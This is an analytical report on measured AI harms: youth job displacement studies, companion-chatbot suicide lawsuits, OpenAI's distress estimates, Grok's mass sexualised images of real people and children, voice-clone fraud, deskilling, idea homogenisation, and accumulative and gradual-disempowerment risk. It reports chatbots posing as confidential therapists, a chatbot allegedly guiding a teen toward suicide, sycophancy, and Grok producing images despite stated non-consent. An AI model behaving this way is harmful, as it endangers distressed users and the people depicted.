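Hiring has also been weak in general. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young workers with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't the main cause. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) describes a slowdown in summer jobs for teenagers, even in sectors that AI barely affects. Both findings are good reasons not to blame AI for all of a bad job market, but they don't explain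 why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than other young people.

A more serious doubt is that the gap may be smaller outside ADP's client firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but not on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain part of the disagreement, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their 19% figure to the whole economy.

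### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because unemployment among recent graduates is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no unusual rise, either in these graduates' own unemployment rate or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whom official unemployment figures leave out, added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

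Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear change in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. They estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers. They could easily have missed a rise of half a point, which would be roughly 200,000 people in the most exposed quarter of the American labour force. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result they describe as barely statistically significant.

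A Yale Budget Lab analysis published on 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The analysis also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workers used AI, which most American researchers don't. They linked their Danish survey to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations had lost ground in Denmark too. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the firms that use it to hire fewer of them, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their employment of young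 people any more than other firms.

The financial company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs studied spending data from more than 21,000 American firms. They found that entry-level employment grew by 12% over two years at the firms that invested most in AI, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

### Why the results differ

| Study | Period and people | Outcome | Result |
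|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026, ages 22–25 | Number of jobs | 19% gap |
| Fairlie and Wu | US survey, summer 2026, recent graduates | Unemployment | No significant rise |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US survey to early 2026, all ages | Unemployment | No clear effect |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | The same survey, ages 22–25 | New jobs started | 14% fall, barely significant |
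| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark to December 2024, 11 occupations | Earnings and hours | No average effect above 2% |

Most of these results can be true together. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, payroll data will show one fewer young programmer, but unemployment surveys will count her as employed. Only earnings data would show that she is worse off.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a study by US Census Bureau researchers, measures each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates took before AI tools spread. The September version reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed new graduates, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

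The Danish data may also have ended too early to include much of an effect. The records stop in December 2024, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other causes, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. Competition can distort the comparison too. Suppose two rivals each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110, while the other shrinks to 80. Adopting AI appears to increase employment, although the industry has lost ten jobs. A firm that doesn't use AI might also stop hiring because it plans to adopt it next year, which would hide AI's effect on hiring. So the Danish and Ramp results are good evidence that firms using AI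 are not replacing beginners on a large scale, but weaker evidence that AI has not reduced the total number of jobs for beginners.

Sources also differ on layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its findings as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, but their own national data don't show such an increase.

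### Cuts made in expectation of AI

A company that doesn't use AI can still cut jobs because of it. If managers expect next year's model to do the work of junior analysts, they have little reason to train new ones this year. A hiring freeze is an easy response to such a forecast because reversing it costs much less than rehiring people after a layoff.

It is hard to tell how common this is because companies' explanations aren't reliable. Brookings points out that chief executives can take more pride in blaming a layoff on AI than in admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. SIEPR suspects that some layoffs announced as AI-related have more to do with past over-hiring or with freeing up cash to invest in AI. It also cites human resources executives who say that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and unfilled vacancies than in dismissals.

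Other surveys suggest that few companies have changed their staffing much because of AI. In US Census data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. But managers may not count a vacancy they never advertised, so a survey like this is likely to miss some cuts made in expectation of AI.

### Displacement and net harm

Displacement means AI takes over work that people did or would have done. It causes net harm to workers only if they are worse off after counting new jobs, changes in pay, and what they lose in moving between jobs.

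The method behind the 19% figure can produce a large gap even when total employment doesn't change. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations, and AI leads ten of them to take jobs in the second group instead of the first. The numbers become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, but all 200 people still have jobs. The real figures are similar. In the payroll sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so the young still fell behind.

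Whether the ten who moved are worse off depends on the jobs they found. The fall in earnings among American graduates suggests that many have taken worse ones. In Denmark, the earnings of people who used chatbots and switched occupations grew 12 points faster than those of other employed workers. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of AI, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try a new tool and to find a better job. A bad first job can also deprive someone of experience that later employers would have paid for, and that loss will take years to show up in the data.

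Some workers can suffer even when workers as a group gain. If ten people each lose $20,000 a year and 1,000 people each gain $300, the group is $100,000 a year better off, but this does not reduce the losses of the ten.

### Which stage the harm belongs to

When a company uses AI instead of hiring someone, the harm occurs in deployment. Much of the cause lies there too, because an employer can use the same model to replace a junior employee or to help one. This is the clearest support in the jobs evidence for the view that AI's harms come from its use.

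A harm is better attributed to an AI model's development when the developer could have avoided it without giving up what makes the model useful. For example, OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o to flatter people less, and ChatGPT would have been a better product. The developer of a model that handles insurance claims can't prevent job losses this way, because the ability that displaces claims clerks is the one insurers pay for. That ability does come from training, but if that were enough to attribute the job losses to development, nearly every harm from AI would be attributed to it.

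Job cuts made in expectation of AI are harder to classify as harms from its use. If a bank turns down a graduate because of a forecast about AI, the graduate loses the job before the bank has used any model, and perhaps before anyone has trained the model it expects. The harm originates in the bank's decision, but developers can influence that decision by what they say about their future products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If an employer stops hiring because of such a prediction, people lose jobs even if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

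Developing AI can also cause job losses more directly. If a company that builds models dismisses staff to pay for data centres, the cost of development causes those losses, whether or not anyone uses the models.

Neither the development of AI nor its use is an obvious place to prevent these job losses. A developer's tests can show that a model drafts good contracts, but not whether law firms will respond by cutting staff or by taking on more clients. An inspector visiting the firms would find ordinary business decisions. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, therefore suggests acting on the labour market itself. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would help young people who can't find work, even if interest rates turned out to be the main reason they can't.

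## Harm to users and to people targeted with AI

Some harms from AI can be traced to a particular conversation, image or phone call, and the victim can usually describe what happened. The victim may be the person using the AI, such as a teenager who grows attached to a chatbot, or someone who never used it, such as a woman whose photo a stranger has altered with AI. By contrast, when AI leads a firm to hire fewer people, nobody can name the applicants who lost out.

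These harms all occur in deployment, but their causes lie, to varying degrees, in how a company trains a model, what product it builds around the model, and what a user does with the product.

### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

People talk to companion chatbots for company, emotional support or role-play. On Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, users create characters with their own personalities and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Children and teenagers have always made up a large share of its users.

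Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, accusing it of sexually and emotionally abusing her son, and several more families later sued too. Character.AI settled the cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount, according to a second article by Harrison Dupré (2026), so there was no verdict on whether the chatbots had caused a death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement.

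OpenAI has faced similar claims. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that in one case, a teenager's family alleges ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. Chat logs can establish what a chatbot wrote to him, but proving that he would have lived if it had written something else is much harder and requires other evidence.

If the allegations against Character.AI are true, training, product design and users all contributed to the harm. Training enabled the model to play a convincing role. The company chose to offer open-ended role-play to minors. Users wrote many of the characters, and some teenagers were probably already in distress when they started talking to them. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that consumer groups testing the service found a chatbot that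 posed as a therapist and promised that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". A developer can train a model not to pose as a therapist, and a company can remove such characters from its site.

Character.AI made its largest change in 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This product change probably protected teenagers, at least those who had given their real age, more than any adjustment to the model would have. In 2026 the company also announced measures to direct users who mention self-harm to mental health resources.

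Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Legal fees contributed, but the company had never made much money, and running the models cost more than the service brought in. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the app in December. The deal includes $24.7 million in cash and still needs a court's approval, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI itself announced a winning bid of over $32 million.

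More than 40 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' data. They counted over 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI has since said the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. For adults, the sale creates a privacy risk that would remain even if the chatbots never ran again.

### From a small rate to a large number

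Lawsuits describe individual cases. For ChatGPT there is also an estimate of how many users are in serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, puts the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so

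people = rate × users = 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million

At a service with 10,000 users, the same rate would mean 15 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that another 0.15% might have a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would also be wrong, since many of the same people are probably counted in more than one week.

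OpenAI calls the figures provisional and explains that, for a condition this rare, finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. For example, if 800,000 users, or 0.1%, were considering suicide in a given week, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 by mistake. The total would be the same 1.2 million people, but 40% of them would be false alarms. These error rates are invented. The reported number can also be too low, if the detector misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

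### Distress and harm

Even a perfect detector would only count people in distress. Some people in any large population are suicidal, and they may tell a chatbot about it for the same reason that others tell a friend or a doctor. The harm that the chatbot causes depends on what would have happened otherwise:

additional attempts = people in distress × (chance of an attempt with the chatbot − chance without it)

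Suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million people would attempt suicide if they had no chatbot. OpenAI's estimate would be the same whether talking to ChatGPT raised this to 1.1%, causing 1,200 additional attempts, or lowered it to 0.9%, preventing 1,200.

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't have the chatbot, or who had different versions of it. They couldn't ethically leave suicidal people without help for a study, but a company could introduce a safer model in some regions a few weeks before others, and researchers could compare emergency admissions for self-harm. They would need health records as well as the company's data, because chat logs often don't show what happened to the user afterwards.

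Less severe outcomes are easier to study in experiments. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who together exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

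Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

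Earlier research found both benefits and possible harms. Some studies found that short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one suggested that it could help prevent suicide. But some users of the companion app Replika came to treat it as a being whose needs they had to look after, which could harm their mental health.

### What OpenAI changed

In response, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and used post-training to help its model recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to professional care. It also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, added reminders to take a break, and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

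After these changes, the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped by an estimated 65%, which reflects both training and product design. In a second test, which better isolates the model's contribution, clinicians rated answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the new GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Hotlines and break reminders couldn't have produced that difference, so retraining seems to account for much of the improvement. The gap between the two percentages doesn't show how much the product changes contributed, because the first compares GPT-5 with its own August version and the second compares it with GPT-4o.

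Both figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether users were safer. OpenAI also defined what counted as a bad reply, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, if bad replies do some harm and the model now gives far fewer of them, the harm has probably fallen.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. The lack of such a test had mattered in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A good part of the work of preventing harm to distressed users can therefore happen during development, even though the harm occurs in private conversations.

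### Grok and sexual images of real people

When someone uses AI to make a sexual image of another person without consent, the person harmed usually has no say in how the model works. The largest known burst of such images came from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok and owned X at the time.

On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering photos of real people (Newswav, *Grok flooded X with over three million sexualized images*). A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon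 Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| | *The New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Who was counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | Just over 3 million in eleven days |

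The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total number of images over the period as 4.6 million, so

101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

The estimate rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Musk and the Center were already opponents, as he had sued it in 2023 over its research on X, in a case that a court dismissed. But the newspaper's own analysis also produced an estimate in the millions.

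Neither total is a number of victims, because one woman could appear in hundreds of images and the Center included images of people in swimwear, some of whom may have consented or asked for the picture themselves. The Guardian reported that in a separate sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing added or removed. Because the samples differ, multiplying the 3 million by three-quarters would not give a reliable figure.

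Grok could produce these images because of its training, but product design largely explains how many it produced. Similar tools already existed. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, but people had to seek it out. X built Grok into an app people already used and published the images there. Users requested the images and coached one another on how to word the requests.

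### Restrictions on Grok and what followed

X placed two limits on Grok's image creation, either of which it could have imposed before launch. On 8 January it restricted image creation to people who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it said that nobody could ask Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures there, though it still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

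The limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Explicit deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The January changes therefore reduced public abuse on X much more reliably than they reduced the making of such images.

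In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that a model usually can't determine whether someone in a picture has consented, but in these cases the users had said that the subjects had not. A developer could train a model to refuse such requests without making it refuse all nude images, although some users would respond by lying about consent.

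Regulators moved much more slowly than the images spread. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January. By October, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, was deciding whether X had broken its legal duties. A European Commission investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that existing law should have helped prevent the episode. The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce their risks every year, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports. In one, it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

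The European Union has since banned AI systems that make such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, companies may not put these systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, and the ban also covers using a system for this purpose. Vergnolle doubts that another law will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they have. That is a fair concern, but the ban sets a condition that a product must meet before release, while X's risk reports dealt with a service already in use.

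### Who answers for an image

Courts now have to divide responsibility between users and companies. In July 2026 xAI sued a man from South Carolina, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material and designed his prompts to get around its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that this appears to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. At the time, xAI was also defending itself in several courts against people who say the company should be held responsible for what its users make.

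A class action in the United States makes allegations about the training, release and use of AI image tools. One plaintiff, a minor, says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11, and the suit alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other tools. The suit also names Stability AI, which released the image model Stable Diffusion. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), the suit claims that the company trained an early version of the model on a dataset containing explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards, and later weakened stronger safeguards after users complained.

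If these allegations are true, it was the stepfather who chose to harm her, and a stricter Grok might only have sent him to another tool, though the makers of those tools could have restricted them too. The earliest safeguard would have been to remove explicit images from the training data. In a separate case, a survivor alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok itself made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If so, misuse of one version would help to build the next. These are all plaintiffs' claims that a court would still have to test.

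### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Scammers use AI to clone voices, forge identity documents and make realistic videos of people their victims trust. Fraud is prominent among recorded AI incidents, but official loss figures give a better idea of how much damage it does. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints mentioning AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million* gives the totals:

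| | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | About $20,700 |
| Complaints mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million | About $39,900 |
| Share mentioning AI | 2.2% | 4.3% | |

The higher average doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable, because $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, the costliest kind of internet crime with or without AI. Calls that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is less than 1% of the AI-linked total, although such a call can devastate the family that receives it.

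AI fraud also doesn't seem to target old people much more than other internet crime does. Americans aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-linked losses, or 39%, according to AARP (2026). They accounted for about 37% of all internet crime losses.

Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if there had been no AI-linked losses in 2024, the $893 million in 2025 would account for only about a fifth of the increase. According to iTnews, the FBI cautioned that the true AI-linked figure could be larger. But some victims would have lost the money even if the scammer hadn't used AI. If AI made the difference in a quarter of the reported AI-linked losses, for example, it would have caused about $220 million of them, but the FBI's count doesn't measure the real fraction.

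Scams like these come mostly from how people use AI, though training gives models the ability to imitate a voice or face, which also has honest uses such as dubbing films. Product design also matters, because a voice-cloning service can check that a speaker has agreed before it copies their voice, and a social network can check who is paying for an advert.

The European Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over the second check on 3 December 2026. It found that Facebook and Instagram had shown millions of scam adverts billions of times in the EU, some of them with AI-made public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. Meta can still contest the finding. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scams and sharing warning signs with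 banks. These measures don't depend on detecting AI, so they would work equally well against an advert with a real photo and a false caption.

In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are falling for cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. According to the FBI release reprinted in HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*, the operation has reduced losses by more than $500 million. That estimate depends on how much more the victims would have paid without a warning, which nobody can observe directly. But a warning can stop the next payment even if the scammer uses a model he built himself or one whose safeguards no longer work.

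## Harms that build up across many uses

A diffuse harm comes from very many uses of AI together, and nobody can trace it to a single use the way they can trace the harm from a scam or a deepfake. It can happen without an accident or misuse, even if every use goes as planned and leaves the user better off.

Imagine that 30 students each write an essay on a subject with 100 possible angles. If each student picks an angle at random, the class will cover about 26 different ones:

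expected number of angles = 100 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 26

Now every student gets an assistant that improves their writing but only ever suggests the same ten angles. All 30 essays get better, and the class covers about ten angles instead of 26. If only one student had used the assistant, the expected number would still have been 26. The loss depends on how many people use the assistant, and you can't find it in any single essay. (It also depends on what the writing is for. Thirty similar thank-you letters do no harm.)

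Errors can build up in the same way, for example when security checks run on one model and share its blind spot. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes the general concern, known as algorithmic monoculture. If ten employers share a hiring model that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, all ten may reject the same good applicants, even though no employer makes more mistakes than it would with its own equally accurate model.

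### Doctors who got used to AI

Small effects can also add up in one person, such as when someone lets AI do a task so often that they get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The AI may have helped the patients it was used on but harmed other patients, whose doctors had become less attentive without it.

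That explanation is uncertain. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The statistical range for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

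| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't exclude a smaller one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

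Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that the Polish result needs confirming.

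### Learning with and without a chatbot

Students have more to lose than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. The version that gave hints avoided part of this loss.

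*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Half of them had an assistant that already had the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

| Final problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
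|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (within chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass that filter with the assistant's help. When the researchers instead tested everyone's ability beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. Because the test came right after the AI was taken away, some of the gap may also reflect annoyance or surprise rather than lost ability. Still, a longer study found an effect in the same direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45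 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 points lower than those who hadn't.

Other experiments find that AI helps students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which is fairly large for education.

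Much seems to depend on what students ask AI to do. In the undergraduate experiment, students who had AI explain things stayed ahead a week later, while those who had it write for them did not, though only about six students used it only for writing. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. These participants chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

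Contractor and Reyes also gave everyone the same amount of time, and warn against concluding that widespread use will raise learning overall. A student at home can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. Students may therefore learn more per hour with AI but still learn less over a year.

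### Falling variety in writing and ideas

Doshi and Hauser found that giving writers ideas from a model improved their individual stories but made the stories more alike, and other researchers found the same for essays and brainstorming, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). A comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay. Science may have the same problem. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which researchers who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase in output and citations.

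The effect doesn't appear in every study. Contractor and Reyes found that essays written with AI were no more alike than the others, even though they contained far more machine-written text.

Two critiques from 2026 cast doubt on some of the broader claims. Researchers usually measure sameness by having software turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculating the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that two texts say similar things. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then to its first 150. With one common type of software, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 because the texts were longer. That increase is eight times the rise in similarity that Fengming Liu had earlier reported among conservative commenters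 after ChatGPT's launch. After Liu and Shu corrected for length, the difference he had found between conservatives and liberals disappeared. The two groups had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Text length is a serious problem for studies that track websites over time but less so for experiments, and Liu and Shu treat Doshi and Hauser's effect as genuine.

The other critique concerns the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues' claim that different companies' models give much the same answers. In their main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers supposedly fell into two groups, comparing time to either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer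 comparisons. They also found that the original threshold would count 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas as nearly the same.

Four in five answers mentioned a river, which is still a high share. But nobody asked a matching group of people for metaphors, and many of them might have mentioned a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the hivemind is unproven rather than false. They also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, so users could correct some of the sameness themselves.

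### How small harms could become a catastrophe

None of these findings is anywhere near a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that harms of this size could nevertheless lead to one. Most writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, describes a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. She calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her accumulative hypothesis has three steps:

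1. AI causes many serious but survivable disruptions, for example to jobs, elections, security and trust.
2. These disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks.
3. A moderate shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and society can't recover.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and that eight disruptions each lower this limit by 10. The society could once have survived a financial crisis of size 30, but such a crisis now exceeds the remaining limit of 20. None of the eight disruptions would have looked like an existential threat at the time.

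Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs no final shock. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
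3. If AI takes over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so that a company with more economic power can also buy more political influence.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose control over their future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

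A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. This shift can happen without anyone planning it, because each firm that replaces its workers with AI may be making a sensible decision, and a firm that refuses may lose to competitors that replace theirs.

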